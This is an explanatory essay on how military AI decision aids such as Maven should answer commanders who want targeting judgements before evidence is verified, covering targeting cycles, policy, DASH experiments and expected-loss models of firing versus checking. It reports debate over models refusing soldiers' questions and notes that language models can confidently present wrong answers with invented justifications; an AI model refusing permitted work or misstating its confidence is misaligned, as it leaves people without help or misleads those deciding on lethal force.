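# How an AI decision aid should answer when commanders want a judgement before it can be verified

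## How AI aids are used in targeting and what checking a target takes

A military AI decision aid is software that analyses intelligence, identifies contacts or proposes targets or plans, and leaves the decision to a person. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use such software in war, and China is experimenting with it. Suppose an officer preparing an air strike asks one of these systems whether a certain building is still a military site, and wants the answer in two minutes. The system can draw on a database entry and a satellite image that show the building as part of a barracks, but both are three years old and nobody has checked the building since.

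The aid has four possible replies. It can give a *best guess*, the most likely answer without saying how likely it is to be wrong: "Yes, it is a military site." It can answer with *stated uncertainty*, giving the probability, the weakest evidence and the main alternative: "Probably military, about 70%, but the newest image is three years old and the building may have passed to civilian use." It can *defer*, declining to judge because the evidence is insufficient and naming the missing check: "The evidence is too old to tell; an image from this week is needed." (Machine-learning papers call this abstention.) Or it can make a *policy refusal*, because its developer or owner has ruled the request out whatever the evidence: "This system does not assess targets." Deferral and policy refusal both leave the officer without a yes or a no, but only a deferral can be resolved by new evidence.

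The 70% figure is useful only if the aid has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of a hundred buildings that a well-calibrated aid marks as military at 70%, about seventy are military. Even then, the officer may misuse the figure. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the officer treats 70% as a yes and never opens the image. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative. For example, an officer who once saw the aid mistake a bus for a missile launcher may now prefer hunches, which are wrong more often than the aid.

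None of the four replies amounts to *verification*, which means checking the target against current, independent evidence before acting on it. Attackers are also expected to do this under the law of armed conflict. The evidence must be independent because a second database that copied its entry from the first adds no new information. It must be current because military buildings can become civilian, as a school in Minab, Iran, had done years before a US missile hit it in February 2026. A new image might settle the officer's question, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that nobody can remove the uncertainty from other questions commanders put to these systems, such as what the enemy will do next.

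### From detection to approval

A target often begins as an object that a computer-vision model picks out in satellite or drone imagery, with a label that an analyst confirms or corrects. Several offices then handle it. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose account appears in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, describes the American process in six steps. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate works through satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, and builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to the available munitions. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes. The strategy and plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turns the plan into orders for the units that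 will carry it out.

In this sequence, the intelligence staff establish what the building is. The weaponeer and the lawyer base their work on a description of the target. An outdated entry can therefore get through every later stage, even if everyone involved is careful, unless one of them asks how old the evidence is.

How long this takes depends on the kind of strike. For planned air strikes, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the joint air tasking cycle, the US procedure that turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. The cycle runs for 72 hours, and some of its stages overlap.

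| Stage | Hours before the day of strikes | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn strategic guidance into direction for the air campaign |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets; issue a prioritised list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons; assign aircraft, crews and refuelling |
| Production of orders | 18 to 12 | Write the air tasking order, with call signs and radio frequencies |
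| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | Fly the missions and adapt to events |
| Assessment | During and afterwards | Work out what the strikes achieved |

The question about the building belongs to target development. That stage lasts 24 hours, and the whole cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. The 24 hours cover the whole stage, so the timetable doesn't show how long it takes to check one building. But it does limit how recent the evidence can be. If the staff settle the list 36 hours before the day of strikes begins, the evidence behind it is at least a day and a half old when the first aircraft attacks, and up to two and a half days old for the last, unless someone looks again.

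A slow process can still produce errors. Staffs have done much of this work in spreadsheets and slides, which are hard to keep consistent across commands. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that mix-ups between versions risk harm to civilians and *fratricide*, an attack on one's own or allied forces. Software that holds one current list for everybody would remove this source of error, though the air-tasking tool they propose does not yet exist.

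Targets that appear during operations go through a separate procedure, which the US military calls dynamic targeting. It can handle a target in less than 72 hours, but only a few at a time, because commanders keep only a small number of aircraft on call. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. An aid has produced a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then shows that the target is preparing to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The aid offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes, all working from what the same aid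 has given them.

In air defence there may be no time for such a conference. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound near sea level covers about 680 metres a second, so it would reach a ship about 44 seconds after the ship's radar detected it 30 kilometres away. Armed forces have therefore long accepted some automatic firing. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators switch that mode on.

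### Who sets the two minutes

The missile sets a *genuine deadline*, a time limit that comes from the threat itself. The officer with the building almost certainly faces an *imposed deadline*, one set by the officer's own side, such as a quota of targets for the first day of a campaign. The building will still be there tomorrow, so if the answer takes an hour, the planners may have to reschedule the strike or substitute another target. If a ship's crew has to wait an hour for an answer about an incoming missile, it will come too late to use.

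A target that is preparing to move falls between the two cases. The enemy sets the deadline, but a commander who waits usually loses only an opportunity. If the target is a loaded missile launcher, the people it was about to fire on may die, and the deadline is then as real as in air defence.

Imposed deadlines can have good military reasons. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, growing frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit new priority targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American commanders in the 2026 war valued speed because it let them disable Iranian forces faster than those forces could recover. Delaying a strike on one building by an hour may also hold up the aircraft, tankers and escorts that planners have scheduled around it. Still, somebody in the chain of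 command can extend an imposed deadline, unlike the one set by the missile, if they decide the missing image is worth the wait.

### What the Maven Smart System does

More is public about the Maven Smart System than about any other American decision aid. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by sorting through drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. By March 2026, every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in each region of the world, was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

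Maven puts many streams of intelligence on one map. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user can select a box, compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects, all in the same program. Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalls that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

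Palantir later connected language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users ask questions in ordinary language, upload documents for analysis and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Until 2026 the model behind the platform was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

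Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Defense One, following Joshi, reports that Claude does not itself recommend targets but helps the other modules work together and simplifies the operator's job. Klare describes the combined system as able to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. Both can be right if other parts of Maven do the ranking and the language model only retrieves it and puts it into words. For the officer with two minutes, this difference matters less than it seems. If the question about the building is typed as a sentence, the language model writes the reply, and the reply's wording determines whether the officer learns that the image is three years old. CSET warns that such models can confidently present incorrect information and invent justifications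 for it.

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. With the system, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, and CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.) This comparison measures the saving in staff at equal performance, not a gain in speed. The claims about speed are smaller. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses imagery, credited computer vision with a tenfold gain and language models with a further fivefold gain. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about ten times as many as CSIS considers possible without the system.

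A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Staffs don't spend only 86 seconds on each target, because many people work in parallel and target databases are built long before a war begins, but the evidence for targets prepared that early may be out of date. None of the figures shows how many targets were wrong. Time saved on gathering data could have gone into checking each target more closely or into striking more targets. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, which suggests that much of the time went into striking more.

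Fewer staff may also mean fewer chances of catching a mistake, since a staff of 2,000 is more likely to include someone who knows the barracks has closed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise who check one another, while an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to inspect.

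### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover software of this kind. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven, even though it lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. It applies to the targeting computer of an armed drone, but not to a program on a headquarters screen that ranks buildings.

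The gap matters for the officer's question because the directive already has a rule for handing decisions back. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break it off or get further input from the operator. The directive has no matching rule for a decision aid that cannot establish what a building is. The directive also allows for genuine deadlines. Systems that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" can skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, not people.

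The Pentagon treats decision aids lightly on the grounds that a person still decides. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this responsibility does not establish control, because the software has already narrowed the options by the time the person sees them, and its recommendations are hard to check independently under time pressure. Their argument is stronger. An officer who reads only "Yes, it is a military site" is fully responsible for the strike but cannot tell that the answer rests on an old photograph.

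Moves to change the policy came within one week in June 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should extend the definition of an autonomous weapon from the munition to the software that commands it. This would leave out most decision aids, because the proposed definition still covers only systems that can select and engage targets without a person.

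A broader provision in Congress, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would make the Pentagon write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The wording names target development and weaponeering, so it would cover both Maven and the officer's question. The Senate's version, which its committee finished on 10 June, is more detailed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that it would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. Liang judged the Senate version's passage uncertain.

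*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the update was still pending on 24 July. The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first check whether it has been replaced.

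## The case for giving the best guess at once

A commander who has two minutes to make a decision must make it even if the decision aid has not answered. Officers and officials who want an immediate best guess start from that fact. They argue that delay leads to deaths and that an aid that doesn't answer leaves the commander to guess without help. They add that the commander, who bears the responsibility, should judge how much evidence is enough.

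### Delay, silence and command

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a defence forum in December 2025 that he aims to win with the smallest loss of people, capability, money and time (Reagan Foundation transcript, *Deterrence by Design*, 2025). He treats faster decisions as one way to do this. If a headquarters finds a missile launcher and destroys it within ten minutes, the launcher can't fire after that. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop, March 2026).

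In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not telling anyone to answer before the evidence is in. But he also ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for a set of leading projects, one of which develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the attack itself. Staff whose superiors grade them on cycle time have a reason to prefer the aid that answers first.

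Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the most extreme example of this argument, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile (SecurityWeek, *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*). He argued that a human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, while an automatic response would carry little risk because it would be aimed at an attacking object in space. Michael put such cases to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during their dispute over the limits on Claude. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates one exchange to early December 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports another in January about an intercontinental ballistic missile. Michael recalls Anthropic offering an exception if the Pentagon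 called each time, but Anthropic has called that account "patently false", according to Pirate Wires.

Whatever Anthropic answered, Michael's example works because everyone already knows what the object is, and a mistaken shot in space would hit hardly anything friendly. The officer asking about the old barracks has a harder problem, because he or she doesn't know what the target is. Even people who want to slow weapons down accept Michael's case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes at least five seconds of human review before most lethal decisions, but exempts the interception of incoming fire, where physics sets the time available.

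The argument that an AI's silence could endanger troops came up after the American raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its model. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Michael, a top Pentagon official, took it as a warning. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes his fear that in the next such fight "some refusal happened" and "we left our people at risk". FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who develop military models themselves, found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that public models refuse many soldiers' questions. US Army veterans wrote the test set to include questions a model might consider unsafe. Both complaints concern policy refusals, but an AI that defers its answer also leaves the commander to carry on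 without a judgement.

Relying on the commander's own judgement is also risky. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened before Project Maven began, in armed forces with large staffs and rigorous procedures. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told Congress in May that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster "and often more accurately" than any analyst alone. If an aid's guess is right more often than the commander's, and the commander will act anyway, withholding the guess makes the decision worse.

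The case for giving a best guess at once depends largely on whether the officer will act even without one. With a missile on the way, the officer will. But under an imposed deadline, an officer who gets no answer may ask for a new image or move the strike to the next day, and so check instead of guessing unaided.

The third claim is about authority. An essay in The Jerusalem Post on AI in Ukraine and Israel describes the commander as the sole decision-maker, who sets the mission, the rules of engagement, when to break off and how confident the machine must be before it acts. On this view, an aid that withholds its judgement because the evidence is weak applies a standard of proof that no commander chose. Anthropic accepts the premise, at least for itself. Amodei wrote in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions".

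The commander's right to set the standard of confidence is a good reason for the aid to answer, and also for it to state its confidence as a figure. A commander who has decided to strike only at 90% confidence can't apply that rule if the aid answers only "military".

Commanders also don't all want the same thing. Paparo told the forum, "The more defensive you are, the more you should rely on machines", and warned against losing human agency over offensive operations. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, urged great care in bringing AI into lethal operations. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) reports that he accepted that AI could determine what to hit, but said that people must have confidence that it delivers violence only where they intend.

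The war with Iran has also cast doubt on the value of speed. In July 2026, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that Iran was still attacking US forces in late November and still blocking most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism doesn't apply to a ship under attack, where survival depends on seconds, but it does apply to the officer with the barracks, whose two-minute deadline exists only because somebody expects a faster campaign to be more successful.

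### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas comparing AI tools with unaided staffs, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Each time, industry teams and one Air Force team built software within about two weeks, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight, worked on simulated combat.

In the first experiment, crews had to work out which actions toward an object, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable. They played one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that with the software the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors about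 as often as people did. Practice may account for part of the gain, because the crews used the software second.

In the second experiment, in July, the software had to choose the best available weapon against an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, it answered in under ten seconds with accuracy "on par" with people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, so an officer trying to read one company's solutions in that time would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

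Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports Major General Robert Claude's comparison of planning software with human staff. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes, a 400-fold difference in rate. He was less satisfied with the quality, because some of the software's plans would not have worked. Their faults were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, and it takes an expert to notice them. People still had to do the slower work of finding the bad plans.

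The third experiment, in September, produced the figures most favourable to AI. Staffs and software both wrote whole courses of action, such as an air strike or the relocation of aircraft from a damaged base. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the staffs took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

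Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them about 20 pages of new material beforehand and kept them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% had reworked every spreadsheet and text in the briefing package so that its software could read them. Ohlund considered none of the industry tools ready for operational use. Writing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

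The 48% came from tired people on unfamiliar ground, and the 97% from the best of several tools with well-prepared data. A real headquarters would probably fall somewhere between. Still, war also puts tired people on unfamiliar ground, and the result supports the claim that an unaided guess can be bad.

The Air Force experiments support a much weaker claim about the barracks. The second took the target's identity as given, and the third scored plans. A staff can check a plan's ranges, fuel and timings, but they can't learn from the plan that a barracks has become a school. The Air Force also compared software with unaided people, not quick answers with cautious ones. More recent trials may come closer to the officer's problem. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer, but the account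 gives no figures for speed or error.

### Firing, holding and checking

A simple calculation shows when firing immediately is the right choice. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an approaching aircraft that doesn't answer radio calls, and the ship's decision aid reports that it is hostile. The captain can fire or hold fire. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile rather than friendly, with civilian aircraft counted as friendly.

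The captain regards killing friends as four times as bad as letting an attacker through, so this example assigns a loss of 4 to attacking a friendly aircraft and a loss of 1 to sparing a hostile one. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. The expected loss of each choice is its average loss over many encounters like this one.

- Firing costs nothing if the aircraft is hostile and 4 if it is a friend, so the expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*).
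- Holding fire costs 1 if the aircraft is hostile and nothing if it is a friend, so the expected loss is *p*.

Firing is better when 4 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

When *p* is above 0.5, "hostile" is the more likely of the two answers, so it is the aid's best guess. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the guess is reasonable, but firing on it is still a mistake. At 0.7, for example, firing has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.7 for holding fire.

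Suppose the captain has a third choice, which is to send a nearby fighter to fly alongside the aircraft and identify it without error. This check takes time, and a hostile aircraft will strike before it is finished with probability *d*. If the aircraft is a friend, the check keeps the captain from shooting it down, and the loss is zero. If it is hostile, the loss is 1 if it strikes first and zero if the captain fires in time. The expected loss of checking is therefore *p* × *d*.

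With *d* at 0.3, the three choices compare like this:

| Probability that the aircraft is hostile | Fire at once | Hold fire | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

When the probability that an aircraft is hostile is 0.95, firing at once is better than waiting for the check. The check would save a friend in one encounter out of twenty, but a hostile aircraft would strike first in more than a quarter of them. A captain who waited for certainty would lose more on average than one who fired, even with friendly lives weighted four to one. This is the strongest case for an immediate answer, and it is correct when the deadline is real.

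If the true probability is 0.7, the expected loss from firing at once is nearly six times that from checking. Checking is also better than holding fire, since it reduces the expected loss from 0.70 to 0.21. The aid gives the same one-word answer, "hostile", in both rows of the table.

Overstating the probability does more harm than understating it. Suppose the aid reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.7. The captain fires, with an expected loss of 1.20, when checking would have kept it to 0.21, so the excess loss is 0.99. If the aid instead reports 0.7 when the true probability is 0.95, the captain checks, with an expected loss of 0.285, when firing would have kept it to 0.20. The excess loss is then 0.085. In this example, the excess loss from overconfidence is almost twelve times that from underconfidence. The case for answering at once therefore depends even more on the aid's calibration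 than on its speed.

No real check is perfect, so suppose this one gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, for both friendly and hostile aircraft. At 0.7, the expected loss from checking rises from 0.21 to about 0.38, still less than a third of the loss from firing at once. At 0.95, the expected loss from checking rises to about 0.37, which strengthens the case for firing.

### How the answer shifts with the stakes and the time

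The same steps give a rule for other stakes. If attacking a friend is *k* times as bad as sparing a hostile, firing at once is better than waiting for a perfect check when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + *d*). When *k* is 4 and *d* is 0.3, this threshold is 0.93. The table lists the threshold for other values.

| Cost of attacking a friend, relative to sparing a hostile (*k*) | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.3 | *d* = 1 |
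|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.962 | 0.714 | 0.455 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.769 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 0.930 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.952 |

In the last column, the check takes so long that a hostile always strikes first. Checking is then no better than holding fire, and the threshold for a ratio of 4 returns to 0.8. The missile that reaches a ship 44 seconds after detection belongs in this column if the check takes a minute.

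The top row fits another of Michael's examples, a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. Shooting down a friendly drone by mistake destroys some equipment, while letting a hostile one through may kill many people, so the ratio is below 1. With no time to check, the laser should fire at anything with more than a 20% chance of being hostile. At 30%, the aid's best guess would be "friendly", and a crew that acted on it would wrongly hold fire. The bottom row is closer to the position of a captain who may be looking at an airliner. Even with no time to check, a 90% chance that the aircraft is hostile is not enough to justify firing.

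For the officer with the barracks, *d* is close to zero because an attack from the building in the next hour is unlikely. Rescheduling the strike still causes some loss, whether or not the building is military. Suppose this loss is 0.05 on the same scale. At a ratio of 4, striking without a check is then better only if the probability that the building is military is above 0.9875. At the 70% in the aid's answer, striking immediately has an expected loss of 1.2, compared with 0.05 for checking first. An immediate strike would be better only if the delay caused a loss above 1.2, which is more than the loss from sparing a real military site altogether.

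For a launcher that is preparing to move, *d* is the chance that it fires before the check is complete, which may be large. If the launcher will probably just drive away, the loss is smaller than 1 because the force may find it again, so the threshold for striking at once is higher.

A commander who wants speed therefore has to know how probable it is that the target is hostile, and a bare best guess leaves this out. Suppose an aid judges ten aircraft hostile, five with probability 0.95 and five with probability 0.7, but tells the captain only that all ten are hostile. If *d* is 0.3, firing on all ten has an average loss of 0.70, and checking all ten has an average loss of about 0.25. A captain who also had the probabilities would fire on the first five and check the others, for an average of about 0.21. Most of that improvement comes from checking, and the probabilities add a little more.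 They matter most when no check is possible. Without them, the captain's best choice is then to fire on all ten, with an average loss of 0.70. A captain who has them can fire on the first five and spare the others, which lowers the average to 0.45.

Supporters of the immediate answer can reply that commanders don't need to read a percentage while a missile is approaching. The commander can set a probability threshold in advance, as the essay in The Jerusalem Post envisages for machines at the front, and the aid can then report "hostile" only when the probability exceeds it. This is sensible for a weapon with one job. A ship's missile defence over open sea faces much the same stakes and the same few seconds each time, so one threshold may serve for most engagements.

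A fixed threshold suits a headquarters program much less well. The same software may receive questions about a barracks, a launcher and an aircraft within an hour, and the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.2 to almost 1. The aid must also give some reply when the probability falls short. If the threshold is 0.93 and the aid answers "not hostile" at 0.9, it misleads the captain about an aircraft that is very probably an attacker. It could instead answer "probably hostile, but below your threshold", which states its uncertainty.

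## The case for answering with the uncertainty stated

An aid that answers "probably hostile, but below your threshold" gives the captain a judgement and its uncertainty. People who favour stated uncertainty think every reply should contain both. They agree with the admirals that a commander needs an answer in time to use it, but think an answer without its uncertainty misinforms the commander. American intelligence analysts have worked under a similar rule for almost two decades.

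### What Directive 203 asks of analysts

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that expressed confidence in its findings without explaining why. The analysis was badly flawed, and war followed in 2003. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports express their uncertainties properly. This led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It applies to analysts' reports, not software, but an aid that reads intelligence and writes a conclusion does much the same job as an analyst.

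Analysts who express a probability in words must take them from a fixed scale.

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

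A 70% chance that the barracks is military can be described as "likely" or "probable". The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms in one report, because readers might think "likely" and "probable" mean different odds.

The directive also separates likelihood, the chance that a judgement is true, from confidence, which reflects the grounds for the estimate, such as the number and quality of sources and how well the analyst knows the subject. Suppose two buildings each have a 70% chance of being military. The first estimate comes from a single three-year-old image, and the second from ten images taken this week, all of them ambiguous. One new image could move the first estimate to 5% or 98%, but an eleventh image of the second building would hardly change that estimate. An officer asking about the first building should therefore wait for a new image, while one asking about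 the second needs a different kind of source, such as intercepted calls. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Several other provisions apply directly to the barracks case. Analysts should put the main message first, assess plausible alternatives, and say when the age of the information adds to their uncertainty. They must deliver in time for the reader to act, and they should not "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". An analyst who had a useful opinion about the building but replied only that the evidence was too old would break that last rule.

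### How accurate analysts' probabilities are

Analysts' probabilities help a commander only if they bear some relation to events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts in memoranda from Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which briefs government leaders. The forecasts came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa, according to Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*.

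The study measured calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A decision aid needs both, because if 70% of the buildings on a list are military, an aid that answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the officer tell which ones are. The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Discrimination was better among senior analysts and on easier questions. When the analysts were miscalibrated, they were mostly underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. For the captain in the earlier example, underconfidence was much less harmful than overconfidence.

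The data behind the study, published as *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2026), include a Brier score for each forecast. This is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p* and the stated one is *q*, the average score over many such forecasts is

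*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term reflects uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong figure. For buildings with a 70% chance of being military, an aid that states 70% averages 0.21, and one that states 50%, which expresses complete ignorance, averages 0.25. If the officer takes a plain "yes" to mean 100%, that answer averages 0.30, which is worse than either.

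Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the Canadian result but worried that it was not comparable with earlier studies, in which experts did worse. The questions may explain part of the difference. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, quotes a forecast that two countries were each very unlikely to decide on an offensive war within six months. Countries rarely do, so an analyst could score well on many such questions by predicting that nothing would happen. The analysts also had more than two minutes to make their forecasts. The study is good evidence that people can give reliable probabilities when working from secret and incomplete information, but it provides no evidence about software.

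Most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know how good those forecasts are (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*). Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the profession's rules grew out of the opinions of prominent insiders, with little testing, and that some may make reports worse. Directive 203 therefore records what experienced people consider good practice, but doesn't prove that the practice works. Compliance with the directive is also hard to judge. For *Better Together*, 15 raters graded 64 reports on invented problems against criteria from the directive. Individual grades were unreliable, and the researchers recommend groups of at least three raters. An armed force grading an aid's replies in this way would need panels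 too.

### The triage trap

An analyst's report usually answers a question somebody has asked, but a targeting aid also affects which questions come up. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes aircraft with minutes of fuel left and software that highlights one building on a screen. The commander can approve or reject it, but the software has already dropped the other candidates, and with them any rival explanation of what the sensors picked up. Talbert calls this the triage trap.

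Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, which can mislead an officer who can see several candidates. In the triage trap, the officer sees only the system's top-ranked candidate, so training in scepticism does little good because there is nothing to compare it with. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when systems must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this slows decisions somewhat. He would exempt missile defence and drone swarms, and reserve the slower procedure for deliberate strikes.

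A reply about the barracks can meet only part of this demand. "Probably military, 70%" restores the possibility that the building is civilian, but it still leaves out the radar site ten kilometres away that the software ranked second, and the option of not striking. An aid can state its uncertainty about one target and still narrow the commander's choice to that target.

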